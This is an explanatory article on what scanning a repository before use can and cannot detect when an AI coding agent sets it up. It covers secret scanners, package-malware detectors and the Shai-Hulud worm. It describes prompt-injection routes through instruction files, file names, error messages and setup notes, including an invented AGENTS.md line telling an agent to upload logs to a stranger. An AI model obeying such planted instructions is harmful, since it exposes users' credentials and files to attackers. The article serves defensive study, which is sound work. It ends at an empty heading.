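# What scanning a repository before running it can and cannot detect when an AI agent will use it

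## What a coding agent takes from a repository and what a scan can see

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network on a user's behalf. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Much of the work people give these agents starts from a repository, which is a folder of source code, documentation and settings, together with the history of its changes. The user usually copies ("clones") it from a hosting site such as GitHub. The agent treats some of the files as information and some as instructions, and it runs others as programs. Whoever writes the files therefore has some influence over what happens on the user's machine, and a hostile author can use that influence to steal credentials, destroy data or leave a back door. One defence is to scan the files for leaked credentials, hostile code and hostile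 instructions before the agent uses them. Such a scan covers only what is in the repository, so it can establish less when more of what the agent will use comes from elsewhere.

### From cloning to first use

Suppose a user clones an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to "get this project running". Security researchers test agents with nearly the same words. The prompt in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) begins "I just cloned a project" and asks the agent to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loads. To do this, an agent takes roughly the following steps, often going back and forth between them.

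| Step | From the repository | From a package registry | From elsewhere on the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | All files and their history | Nothing | Other repositories that the project links in |
| Read the documentation | README, instruction files, build and test settings | Nothing | Web pages the documentation refers to |
| Install dependencies | Names, versions and sources of packages | The packages, and whatever packages those need | Packages from other servers the repository names |
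| Meet errors and fix them | Error messages in the project's code, documented fixes | Error messages from packages | Anything a fix downloads |
| First use | The project's own code and tests | The code of the installed packages | Data, settings or commands the program fetches |

Cloning copies files and ordinarily runs nothing, although some settings files can start commands as soon as someone opens the folder. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, or can load AGENTS.md instead, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. Both are instruction files, which are text files that an agent reads as guidance for its work. According to the format's own site, AGENTS.md, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and an agent will try to run the checks listed in the file and fix any failures before finishing. The user's explicit request overrides the file,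 but a request like "get this project running" conflicts with almost no instruction that a file could contain.

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight coding agents and found that all of them copied instruction files from the project folder into the model's prompt, seven without notifying the user. Three also included a listing of the folder every time, so even a file's name could contain an instruction.

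An agent may read other files before the README. *EnvPilot* (2026) prompts its setup agent to look first at the files that define how a build server builds and tests the project, then at the dependency lists, then at the README and remaining configuration. This is one system's order, but it suggests that a scan limited to the documentation would miss much of what guides setup.

Most outside code comes in during installation. The repository lists package names and versions, and a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, downloads those packages and everything they depend on from a registry, a public store of packages. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 others.

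Some packages also run code during installation. npm let every dependency do this until July 2026, when version 12 began blocking it unless the project permits it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This gives limited protection against a hostile repository. The permission is stored in the project's package.json file, as npm documents, so the repository's author can grant it in advance. The block also applies only to dependencies, and a project's own install scripts still run, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

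A repository can also change where packages come from. GitHub's bug bounty rules (*npm CLI*) exclude reports that a project's settings file redirects npm to another registry. GitHub considers such files "attacker-controlled content you chose to trust". Agents often accept such redirects without comment. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of a model with a harness (the program around the model that supplies its tools and permissions), ten runs each, on a project whose dependency list named an extra, untrusted package server. Only Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught it every time, and three pairings never did. The same agents nearly always spotted obviously misspelled package names.

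Unfamiliar software often fails on the first attempt, and coding agents are useful largely because they can recover from failure. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which an agent inspects the repository, runs commands, diagnoses what failed and repairs the environment. An attacker can try to supply the repair. Bagmar and Saraf planted an error message recommending a package that neither the README nor the dependency list mentioned, and every agent refused it in every run. A fix is more persuasive when the project's setup notes also recommend it. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) used such a fix to make Claude Code fetch and run a payload that was not in the repository.

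Finally, the agent starts the program or runs its tests, which executes the project's own code along with its dependencies' code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and had Codex with GPT-5.4 work on them. The theft succeeded in 24.9% of runs when the task was to install and build the project, and in 45.5% when it was to run the tests. These rates are not directly comparable, because the hostile code was in a configuration file for the first task and a test file for the second. They do show that running the tests can expose data to theft even if installation did no harm.

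### What the agent is allowed to do

In the basic case, a coding agent acts with the user's own privileges. Anthropic describes what Claude Code can do in the terminal as "Any command you could run". The programs it starts inherit the user's environment variables, which are named values that the system passes to each new program. Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in these variables.

Vendors restrict an agent's access in different ways. When OpenAI's Codex runs on a user's machine, it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that typically confines it to the current folder and turns the network off by default. But an agent that has to download packages needs at least some network access.

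Claude Code long relied on asking the user before each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a plainly dangerous command mixed in with ordinary ones. The classifier that now checks commands by default blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers worked in a throwaway environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone using their own machine. But a poisoned repository can also do harm through a command that looks ordinary, because installing a hostile package takes the same command as installing a harmless one.

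### What a scan has to work with

A static scan examines files without executing them. A pre-run scan is a static scan completed before any code or instruction in the repository takes effect. For a human developer, it would usually have to finish before the first install or build command, but for an agent it has to finish earlier, because an instruction file can take effect as soon as the agent reads it.

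An attack needs to be detected before its code runs, but agents often notice too late. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests with deceptive package names, the agent issued a command to install the attacker's package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those it flagged the problem afterwards. By then any code in the package's installer would have run. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents explicit security rules, the agents warned more often, but successful attacks did not clearly decrease, often because the warning came after the theft.

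The harmful part of an attack is its payload, which may be code or an instruction in plain English. A loader is the visible code or instruction that obtains the payload and activates it. If both are in the repository, a scanner can read the whole attack, though it may not recognise it. If the payload is in a package, the repository shows only a name and a version. A scanner can download and examine that package, provided it gets the same copy the agent will later install. If the payload comes from another server, the repository may show only an address. A scanner can check what the server returns now, but the server may return something different to the agent.

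Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for an attacker. Lee and colleagues use the term more narrowly and class instruction files under *direct* injection, because the agent copies those files straight into its prompt. The wider usage is more convenient for repositories, since in both cases the attacker puts text in a file and waits for an agent to read it.

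### The attacker's position

The attacker controls every file and file name in the repository, including documentation, tests and settings. The attacker also controls any packages they have published and any server the repository contacts. What those servers return can change at any time without leaving a trace in the repository. The attacker does not control the user's request, the agent's model or harness, or the user's machine before the agent starts work. Zhu and colleagues assume much the same. Their attacker can modify any file but does not know what the user will ask or how the machine is set up. Not knowing the request hinders the attacker little, because nearly everyone who clones a project wants it to run.

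Lee and colleagues call a wholly malicious project folder "a relatively strong adversary", useful mainly for studying the worst case. That seems right for a project the user already knows and works on, but anyone who clones a stranger's repository faces that risk. A known project can also become malicious if an attacker steals a maintainer's account or a reviewer accepts a harmful contribution. Bagmar and Saraf show that an attacker can succeed with little access. Their attacker edits setup files such as the README, the dependency list or the Makefile (a file of build commands), but commits no malicious code to the repository. The harmful code is in packages hosted elsewhere.

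### Measuring a detector

Three measures describe how well a scanner separates malicious items from harmless ones. Recall is the share of malicious items the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious.

A scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common malicious items are in the set it scans. If 20 of 1,000 repositories are malicious, and a scanner flags 16 of those and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its recall is 16/20, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Its precision is 16/65, about 25%, so about three in four alarms are false. If 200 of the 1,000 were malicious instead, a scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 160 malicious repositories and 40 harmless ones, and its precision would be 80%. Test sets usually contain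 a far higher share of malicious items than a user would meet.

In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent a new ability. For the most serious categories, they report 90–100% recall on 76 confirmed malicious skills and no false positives among 100 popular ones. But they found the 76 by reviewing skills that their scanner had already flagged, so the recall figure doesn't account for malicious skills that every detector missed. Zero false positives among 100 skills is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the first example above, a 3% rate would produce more false alarms than real detections, even with perfect recall.

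### A repository with five faults

An invented repository, Tidewatch, makes it easier to compare what different tools can find. It is a small JavaScript web service that plots tide tables. It works as described and has five independent faults.

1. A leaked key. One of the maintainers has committed a settings file containing a live key to the project's cloud account. The key is a secret, meaning a credential such as an API key, token, password or private key. Nobody intended harm, and the likely victim is the project's owner rather than the user who clones it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found secrets written into 34 skills in one marketplace, some left there by accident.

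2. A stealing dependency. Tidewatch lists a package whose install script collects the user's environment variables and sends them away. The repository contains the package's name and version, plus the entry that permits its script to run under npm 12. The script itself is in the registry. Bagmar and Saraf recall a real case, torchtriton, which took the place of an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch and stole environment variables and login keys. In another, which *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes, a compromised release of the JavaScript library axios pulled in a package that installed remote-control malware.

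3. A log upload. The project's AGENTS.md tells the agent to upload its logs to a given address after any failed run, to help with diagnosis. The address belongs to a stranger. There is no hostile program here, only a sentence in English, and the agent would carry it out with its ordinary tools. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, discuss a relative of this fault: a demonstration skill by the security firm Mitiga Labs, presented as a testing utility, that sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

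4. A remote script. The setup script contacts a web address and runs whatever comes back. On the day the repository is published the reply is a harmless settings command, and the owner of the address can replace it whenever they like. The repository holds the loader and no payload. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found skills that depend on remote content of this general kind in 2.9% of one marketplace and in 21% of their confirmed malicious samples.

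5. A destructive clean-up. The last step of the documented setup, described as freeing disk space, deletes every other folder next to Tidewatch. On many developers' machines that is where their other projects are. The step contacts no server and steals nothing, and every line of it is in the repository.

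## How secret scanners find leaked credentials

A secret scanner searches files and their history for credentials, such as the live cloud key in the invented repository Tidewatch. Secret scanners mostly serve a project's owner, who wants to hear about a leak before a stranger finds it. They offer little help to someone who is about to give a cloned repository to an agent and wants to know whether the repository will do harm.

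### Formats, randomness and live checks

Most scanners start with format rules, which describe the recognisable shapes of the keys that many services issue. Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key IDs, for example, commonly begin with AKIA. Each rule is a regular expression, a pattern of permitted characters and lengths. The scanner reports every string that matches a rule, usually with the type of credential and a severity. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) examined a small open-source scanner that has 43 of these rules.

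Format rules do badly on credentials with no distinctive shape, such as a password someone made up, or a key that is just 32 hexadecimal digits. Many scanners therefore also measure how random a string looks, using Shannon's formula for entropy in bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of its i-th distinct character. In the invented 16-character string "passwordpassword", the letter s appears 4 times (p = 1/4) and six other letters appear twice each (p = 1/8), so H = (1/4 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 bits. In "q7Rz2LmX9vKc4TwB", another invented string of the same length, all 16 characters differ, so H = 16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4 bits. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) sets the threshold at 3.5 bits, which would flag the second string but not the first.

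The method would miss "passwordpassword" even if it were somebody's real password. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so "0123456789abcdef" scores 4 bits as well. A string of n characters can't score above log₂ n, so nothing shorter than 12 characters can reach 3.5.

Software also contains many random-looking strings that are not secrets, such as file fingerprints and encoded images. To reduce false alarms, Gorijala counts a high-entropy string only if the name attached to it suggests a credential, such as apiKey or clientSecret. Other tools give the candidates to a trained classifier. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), the open-source scanner TruffleHog uses patterns and entropy, the scanner Gitleaks uses configurable patterns, and the commercial service GitGuardian uses machine learning.

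A scanner can also check a candidate against the service that issued it. It sends a harmless request with the key, such as asking which account it belongs to. If the service accepts the key, the leak is real and current. A rejection doesn't rule out a leak, because the owner may have revoked the key after other people copied it. The check needs network access and a known issuer, so it doesn't work for a bare password. Gorijala rules out live checks for security assessments because they leave log entries with the provider and can set off alerts. For someone who has just cloned a stranger's project, a live check also means logging in with somebody else's key.

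### Why the history needs scanning too

Git, the system that records a repository's changes, keeps earlier versions of files. If a Tidewatch maintainer commits the cloud key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, the current files no longer contain the key, but a full clone still does. To find it, a scanner has to search past commits, which Gitleaks can do.

Maintainers can remove a key by rewriting a repository's history, but the key stays in any copies other people have already made. Chen, Zhang and colleagues told a marketplace for agent skills which of its listings leaked credentials (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). Most of the developers who had written credentials into their files then removed them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository under other people's control. The dependable remedy is to revoke the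 key at the issuing service, which makes every copy useless.

### How well the scanners do

Mishra tested whether the text around a credential affects detection. Developers usually test a format rule on one or two hand-written examples, nearly always with the key in quotation marks and ending in a letter or digit. Mishra instead generated credentials from the rules and placed them in 12 settings where real ones occur, including configuration files, web addresses and function calls. The tests mainly covered Mishra's own scanner, with 120 samples for each combination of rule and setting. The right rule fired at least 99.7% of the time in ten of the settings, but only 52% of the time when the credential ended in a hyphen, because five rules did not correctly detect where the credential ended. About one in 64 of one email provider's keys would end in a hyphen and go unreported.

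When a credential appeared directly as a function argument, Gitleaks missed six of the nine types it otherwise detected, because its rules accept only certain characters after a credential. TruffleHog was unaffected by the surrounding text but covered fewer types.

Mishra then compared the three tools on 400 generated credentials of ten types, mixed with 700 harmless strings and lines of code. Mishra's own tool found all of the credentials, Gitleaks found 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the generated credentials were, and TruffleHog found 60%. Each tool found either every sample of a type or none, so the comparison effectively has only ten data points. None of the differences is statistically significant, so Mishra does not rank the tools.

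The test's design also explains much of TruffleHog's low score. An AWS credential has two parts, an access key ID that works like a username and a secret access key that works like a password. TruffleHog found none of the AWS key IDs when they stood alone and all of them when the companion secret was in the same file. Mishra, who had live checking turned off, inferred from this behaviour that TruffleHog reports an ID only as part of a pair, but did not read the source code to confirm it. Requiring a pair is reasonable, since an ID without its secret can't log in to anything and can't be checked with Amazon. But a test that puts an ID in a file without its secret will make such a tool look worse than it is.

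*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives quite different results for issue reports, the messages in which users describe a project's bugs. TruffleHog had 94% recall and Gitleaks had 90%, but their precision was only 55% and 49%, respectively.

The choice of test material probably explains most of the disagreement. Mishra gave all ten credential types equal weight, so each type that TruffleHog missed lowered its recall by ten points. Issue reports contain whatever people paste, so common types count for more, and a pasted settings file may well include both halves of an AWS credential. Of Mishra's 700 harmless items, 500 were ordinary lines of code, which few rules would match. High precision is much harder to achieve on the data set from Rahman and colleagues, which they built from strings that had already matched one of 761 patterns. Only 11% of those strings were real secrets,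 and the rest were things like placeholders, dummy keys and redacted values.

Whether Gitleaks or TruffleHog raises more false alarms depends on the code being scanned. *Argus* (2025) ran both on ten popular GitHub repositories, and Gitleaks raised far more. TruffleHog raised more on the three real Python projects that Mishra scanned.

| Test | TruffleHog | Gitleaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mishra: generated credentials | 60% recall, no false alarms | 80–90% recall, no false alarms |
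| Mishra: three Python projects | 27 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
| Rahman and colleagues: issue reports | 94% recall, 55% precision | 90% recall, 49% precision |
| *Argus*: ten popular repositories | 370 false alarms | 635 false alarms |

IssueGuard, Rahman and colleagues' tool, passes each candidate secret and the 200 characters around it to a small language model. It reached 92% precision and 93% recall on their own test set. On 178 real repositories, its recall was 87%, but its precision on secrets fell to 51%, about the same as that of older scanners on issue reports. All of these tools are likely to find most keys in well-known formats, but many of their hits are likely to be placeholders.

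### Credentials that are not in the repository

Even a perfect scan of a repository cannot find credentials that are never stored there. The files may hold only a placeholder, which the build system replaces with the real key when it assembles the application, or the application may fetch its keys after it starts.

Gorijala looked for such credentials in what running web applications send to visitors' browsers. Of about 2,000 applications at one organisation, 113 were serving live credentials. Gorijala used Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual review to compile a list of 194 secrets from their JavaScript files, and ran nine scanners on the same material. The best static scanner, TruffleHog, found 71 of the 194. Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, which is designed for the content that running applications serve, found 151.

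Gorijala took some precautions against bias. The model that drew up the list had no access to SecretSifter's rules or output, and TruffleHog got six extra rules for formats common in the test. On a subset of 129 credentials, those rules raised its recall from 7% to 50%. But the breakdown by type doesn't fit SecretSifter's total. It lists 189 hits for the tool, across types that together contain exactly 194 credentials. Gorijala attributes the difference to credentials with more than one type label, but then the type totals should add up to more than 194. TruffleHog also found none of the 54 gateway keys or 37 encrypted settings blocks, which is odd because the extra rules were meant to cover both. The exact margin therefore deserves little weight.

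TruffleHog read the finished files that the applications served, so the comparison also isn't between scanning a repository and scanning a running application. It might well have found fewer than 71 in the source repositories, because build systems added some of the keys later.

### What a hit says about the repository

A hit means that a credential may be exposed, which usually puts its owner at risk. It is not evidence that anyone meant harm. Chen and colleagues sorted leaks by intent, starting with a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace. They searched the text and code to narrow the sample to 3,156, then ran those in a sandbox with fake credentials. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously and concluded that 520 leaked credentials, 437 through negligence and 83 through malice. All 107 skills with credentials written into their files were in the negligent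 group. The reviewers had to use their judgement to classify intent, but they agreed most of the time.

A clean result does not rule out hostile code, because code can steal secrets without containing any. One of the malicious skills offered weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credentials file and sent the contents to an attacker. In Tidewatch, a secret scanner could find the cloud key but would miss the dependency that steals data, the log upload, the remote script and the destructive clean-up, which contain no credentials. If the maintainers removed the key, Tidewatch would pass the scan and be just as dangerous to run.

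Secret scanners also miss most of the careless leaks in skills. Chen and colleagues found 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) only by reading the skill's text and code together. Another 107 were visible in the code alone and 16 in the text alone. When a leak involves both, each part can look normal by itself. Typically, instructions in the text direct the agent to pass the user's key to a script, and the script forwards the key to a server that isn't mentioned in the text.

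The most common fault, found in 352 skills, was code that exposed credentials in its output, mostly through leftover debugging print statements. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness feeds printed output back to the model, and a later prompt injection can cause the model to reveal the credentials. The user usually supplies the key at run time, so the skill's files contain nothing for a secret scanner to match.

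A leaked credential can still affect people who clone the project if it lets its holder publish code. Anyone who finds a maintainer's npm token can release a malicious version of the package under the maintainer's name, and attackers have automated this.

### Attackers run secret scanners too

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, infecting at least 187 packages. According to Krebs on Security (2025), it used the secret scanner TruffleHog to search developers' machines for credentials. If it found an npm token, it copied itself into the 20 most popular packages that the token gave it permission to modify. It then used tokens stolen from new victims to infect more packages.

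A second version of the worm followed in November and compromised 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Expel's *Stories from the SOC* describes how it downloaded TruffleHog after infecting a machine and ran it over the user's entire home directory, including Git history. It also checked any npm token it found against the registry before using it. The attackers thus used the same format rules, entropy and live checks as defenders.

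The worm's scans also produced false alarms. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data, which the worm had published in 20,649 GitHub repositories. The TruffleHog output contained 339,000 different strings, many of which were not secrets. A large number came from one of the worm's own software components, which the scan had picked up along with the victim's files. After filtering these results and also searching the stolen environment variables, GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked.

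Attackers don't depend on TruffleHog, so blocking it would achieve little. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) examines the source code of a later version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which has its own token patterns and a list of over 100 places to look, including the settings files of AI coding tools.

Removing secrets from a machine reduces what malware can steal, whichever tool it uses. Before letting an agent install anything unfamiliar, a user can run a secret scanner over the home directory and delete or revoke the secrets it finds. Copies are easy to overlook, since each live secret in GitGuardian's data appeared in about eight places on average. Moving secrets to a cloud store helps only if the machine doesn't also hold a login to that store. The November worm contained code to read such stores with stolen cloud logins, although GitGuardian found that this step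 almost always produced an empty file. Some credentials have to stay because the user or the agent needs them, and Microsoft recommends removing unnecessary permissions from those. It also advises package maintainers to replace npm tokens with trusted publishing, which lets a build service release packages without a stored token.

None of this protects the user's files. The November worm tried to delete everything in the home directory if it found no npm token and no GitHub token it could use, even among those already stolen from other victims. The later version could install a monitor that did the same once the owner revoked a stolen GitHub token, so a victim needs to remove the monitor before revoking the token.

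## How package-malware scanners find hostile code

A package-malware scanner checks whether a software package contains deliberately harmful code. In Tidewatch, it is the tool most likely to catch the dependency that steals environment variables. In a large test on known malware, the best of these scanners caught over 90% of it and raised few false alarms. They do worse on newly uploaded packages, and their accuracy on whole repositories is largely unknown.

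### What runs during installation

An npm package can declare scripts to run before, during or after its installation. Until npm 12 blocked them by default, these scripts ran with the user's full privileges, so hostile code could run even if the project never used the package. The attacker who compromised axios relied on this. As *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) recounts, the attacker published a clean version of a helper package, published a version containing the payload eighteen hours later, and then made axios depend on it.

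npm 12 ends each installation with a list of the packages whose scripts it skipped, and npm documents a single command that approves everything on the list. An agent trying to repair a failed build might well run that command, even if the repository, unlike Tidewatch, had not granted the permission in advance.

Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop code that runs when a program loads the package. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 malicious packages from PyPI, the public Python registry, and found that only 35 had their hostile code in the file that runs during installation.

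### How each method would treat one package

Suppose that the install script in Tidewatch's stealing dependency converts the environment variables to text before sending them to a web address.

Pattern rules search for text or function calls that are common in malware. The software company Datadog says early npm rules in GuardDog, its open-source scanner, looked for install scripts and for code that prepares environment variables for sending. The stealing dependency would match both. Harmless packages often match such rules too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two Python packages that both encode data and make a web request. One sends a stranger a system file that lists the user accounts, and the other fetches an image from a server on the same machine. GuardDog and two other rule-based scanners flagged the harmless one.

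Taint analysis traces data from a sensitive source to a place where it could do harm. Here the scanner would mark the environment variables as the source and follow them through the conversion to text to a function that sends web requests. A package that reads a port number from one variable and separately downloads a web page would not match, because no path connects the two. Detection also depends on how strict the rule is. The scanner GENIE has a rule that requires at least three kinds of system data to reach the same web request, so a package that takes only environment variables would not trigger it. Scanners that recognise only JavaScript's own network functions also cannot follow the data if the package sends it with a shell command.

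A learned classifier turns the package into a list of numbers and compares them with those of packages already labelled malicious or harmless. Montaruli and colleagues' detector counts calls to 215 sensitive functions, measures the randomness of text, and checks for suspicious sequences, such as reading information about the machine and then using the network. MalGuard (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also measures how central each sensitive function is in a map of which functions call which. This helped it pass a harmless package that GuardDog had flagged, because most of that package's sensitive functions were peripheral. In the stealing dependency, sensitive functions would make up nearly the whole program.

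A language model can also read the code and judge whether it is malicious. SocketAI queries a model in three rounds and tells it to challenge its earlier conclusions. For example, the model might first flag a tide-table helper that sends out environment variables for no apparent reason, then lower its score when told to reconsider.

IntelGuard, described in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives the model examples of known malware to compare with the code. Its developers collected 8,024 web pages from security firms and kept the 4,420 that explained a piece of malicious code in detail. IntelGuard extracts the code around sensitive function calls, retrieves similar malicious examples with the experts' explanations, and asks the model whether the code fits the package's stated purpose. For the stealing dependency, it would probably retrieve reports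 on earlier packages that sent out environment variables during installation.

### The 2026 npm study

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues ran 11 tools, in 16 variants, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The lead author, Wenbo Guo, also led the work on IntelGuard, which had the best overall score.

The malicious packages came from five research datasets and from public security advisories. npm deletes malware once someone reports it, so the researchers recovered many of the packages from mirrors, copies of the registry. Removing duplicates and empty placeholders left 7,787 candidates. GuardDog and OSSGadget, a pattern-based scanner from Microsoft, then marked suspicious code, and three experts judged its intent without reading the whole package. The researchers kept a package only if at least two experts called it malicious,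 which removed another 1,367. The harmless packages were popular ones that did not appear in the advisories.

This procedure probably overstates how well GuardDog and OSSGadget perform. The experts examined the code that these two tools flagged, so the test was more likely to omit malware that neither tool detected.

The table gives the main results, with false-positive rates calculated from the study's other figures.

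| Tool | Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSSGadget | Pattern rules | 91.6% | 50.4% | 79% |
| Packj, static | Flags any of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| Packj, traced | Also runs the package and records what it does | 95.5% | 56.8% | 64% |
| GuardDog | Pattern rules and taint analysis | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
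| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieved examples | 93.8% | 98.2% | 1.5% |

About 47% of the test packages were malicious, so a tool that flagged every package would have had 47% precision. OSSGadget and the static version of Packj hardly improved on that. Many of OSSGadget's false alarms came from the names of common download programs in README files and comments. Running the packages reduced Packj's false alarms, but Packj still flagged most of the harmless packages.

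Guo and colleagues credit taint analysis for GuardDog's good balance. However, two of its 22 rules, those for install scripts and suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections. Judging by Datadog's examples and descriptions, neither rule needs to trace data. GuardDog also suppresses false alarms with a list of known legitimate install scripts, which may have mattered more than taint analysis.

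The results also come from an older version of GuardDog. Datadog replaced the tool's code rules in June 2026 because the old ones fitted particular examples of malware too closely (Datadog, *Introducing GuardDog 3.0*, 2026). The new version looks for a capability, such as network access, combined with a sign of a threat, such as a suspicious domain or the name of a sensitive variable.

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 points higher. Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how each tool presents evidence to the model. That includes more than retrieval, since SocketAI read at most 20 files per package and its instruction to challenge earlier verdicts led the model to withdraw correct ones. The researchers also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original may do better. In a separate test, accuracy fell by only 2–3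 points when IntelGuard's developers removed the retrieved explanations, so retrieval probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

IntelGuard may also have had an unfair advantage. Its examples come from reports on known malicious packages, and the npm study doesn't mention excluding reports on packages in the test. However, GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and current models would probably improve both tools.

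### Simple malware and ageing classifiers

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious packages. They searched for eight kinds, including scrambled text and checks for an analysis environment, using 53 pattern rules, and an expert reviewed every match. Any technique the rules missed would therefore go uncounted. The researchers think attackers have little reason to hide because npm does not scan packages before publication. Evasion can also make a package easier to detect, because heavy scrambling looks suspicious in itself. Packages that combined four or more techniques were caught by more tools than any other group.

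About 72% of the malicious packages used install scripts, compared with 2.2% of npm packages overall. In 21.2% of the malicious packages, the attack was entirely in the install commands listed in package.json, and no JavaScript file contained malicious code. Guo and colleagues conclude that code-analysis tools cannot detect these attacks however much their developers refine the rules. That is true of tools that examine only the program's code, such as ProfMal, which builds a graph of a package's behaviour and had 77% recall. But GuardDog must have detected some of these attacks, presumably thanks to its install-script rule, because its recall was 90% and could not have exceeded 79% if it had missed them all. All of the packages predate npm 12, so attackers may now move more of their code to files that run later.

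The learned classifiers did worse on newer malware. One version of a classifier called SAP detected 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. ProfMal fell from 90% to 66% over the same years. The malware had become simpler, not better hidden. Packages averaged 12.5 sensitive function calls in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. SAP had learned to associate random-looking text with malware, and short, plain programs contained little of it.

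Gao and colleagues saw a similar decline on PyPI. A classifier they trained on packages from 2021 and 2022 had 82% recall on malware from those years, 59% on malware from 2023 and 52% on malware from 2024.

IntelGuard stayed above 91% on malware from 2021 onwards, and Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieved examples do not go out of date the way learned patterns do. Their test can't establish this, because IntelGuard's library could contain reports from the periods it was tested on. A fairer test would give it only reports older than the malware.

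### Results on new uploads

Malware is much rarer among new uploads than in these test sets. Over 37 days in spring 2025, Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 91,949 PyPI releases, and 216 of them, about one in 425, proved to be malicious. At that rate, a scanner with IntelGuard's scores from the npm study would raise six or seven false alarms for every correct one. The ratio might be lower in practice because the npm study used popular packages, which tend to set off more false alarms than ordinary ones.

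Montaruli and colleagues adjusted their detector to flag only about 0.1% of harmless releases. It caught 92 of the 216 malicious releases (43%) and raised 81 false alarms, about two a day. At a looser setting of 1%, it would have caught 180 but raised 781 false alarms. The strict setting suits PyPI's maintainers, who have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

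Someone about to install a single project can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate. The researchers tried a nominal 10% rate on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used, and got 46 false alarms (2.9%). At that rate, a project with 100 dependencies would produce about three. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial could not measure recall.

An earlier trial showed that a benchmark can overstate performance. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector's recall was about 95% on a standard test set but 69% on 80 days of real uploads. Adding those uploads to the training data helped, and the final version reached 83% in the later trial.

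MalGuard was also less precise on real uploads than on its test set. Gao and colleagues ran it on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. It flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%, compared with 99.6% on the test set. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and 6 were pranks. The researchers don't report how many malicious packages MalGuard missed. It may have missed many, because its false-positive rate was about 0.05%, and Montaruli and colleagues' detector missed 64% of the known malware at that rate.

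### Malware that nobody has reported

A benchmark contains only malware that somebody has already found. If well-hidden malware is less likely to be found, the benchmark will contain too little of it and will overstate recall. The same bias could partly explain why 80.3% of the malware in the npm study used no evasion. Most attackers may not bother to hide their code, or those who do may still be undiscovered. The npm study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

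Field studies only partly solve the problem. Montaruli and colleagues could count 124 misses because other people had reported those packages. Any malicious release that neither their detector nor anyone else noticed counted as harmless. MalGuard's 113 finds and the 54 packages that IntelGuard flagged on PyPI were previously unknown. PyPI's security team had confirmed and removed 24 of the 54. These finds show that scanners can detect new malware, but the number of malicious packages still undetected is unknown.

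Near-duplicate packages also inflate recall. Attackers often publish the same payload under many names, so one rule that catches it can account for hundreds of detections. Datadog found that many of the more than 27,000 malicious packages in its collection were nearly identical, and it now groups similar packages before choosing which to test GuardDog on. The npm study removed exact duplicates but kept packages that shared a payload under different names.

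### From packages to whole repositories

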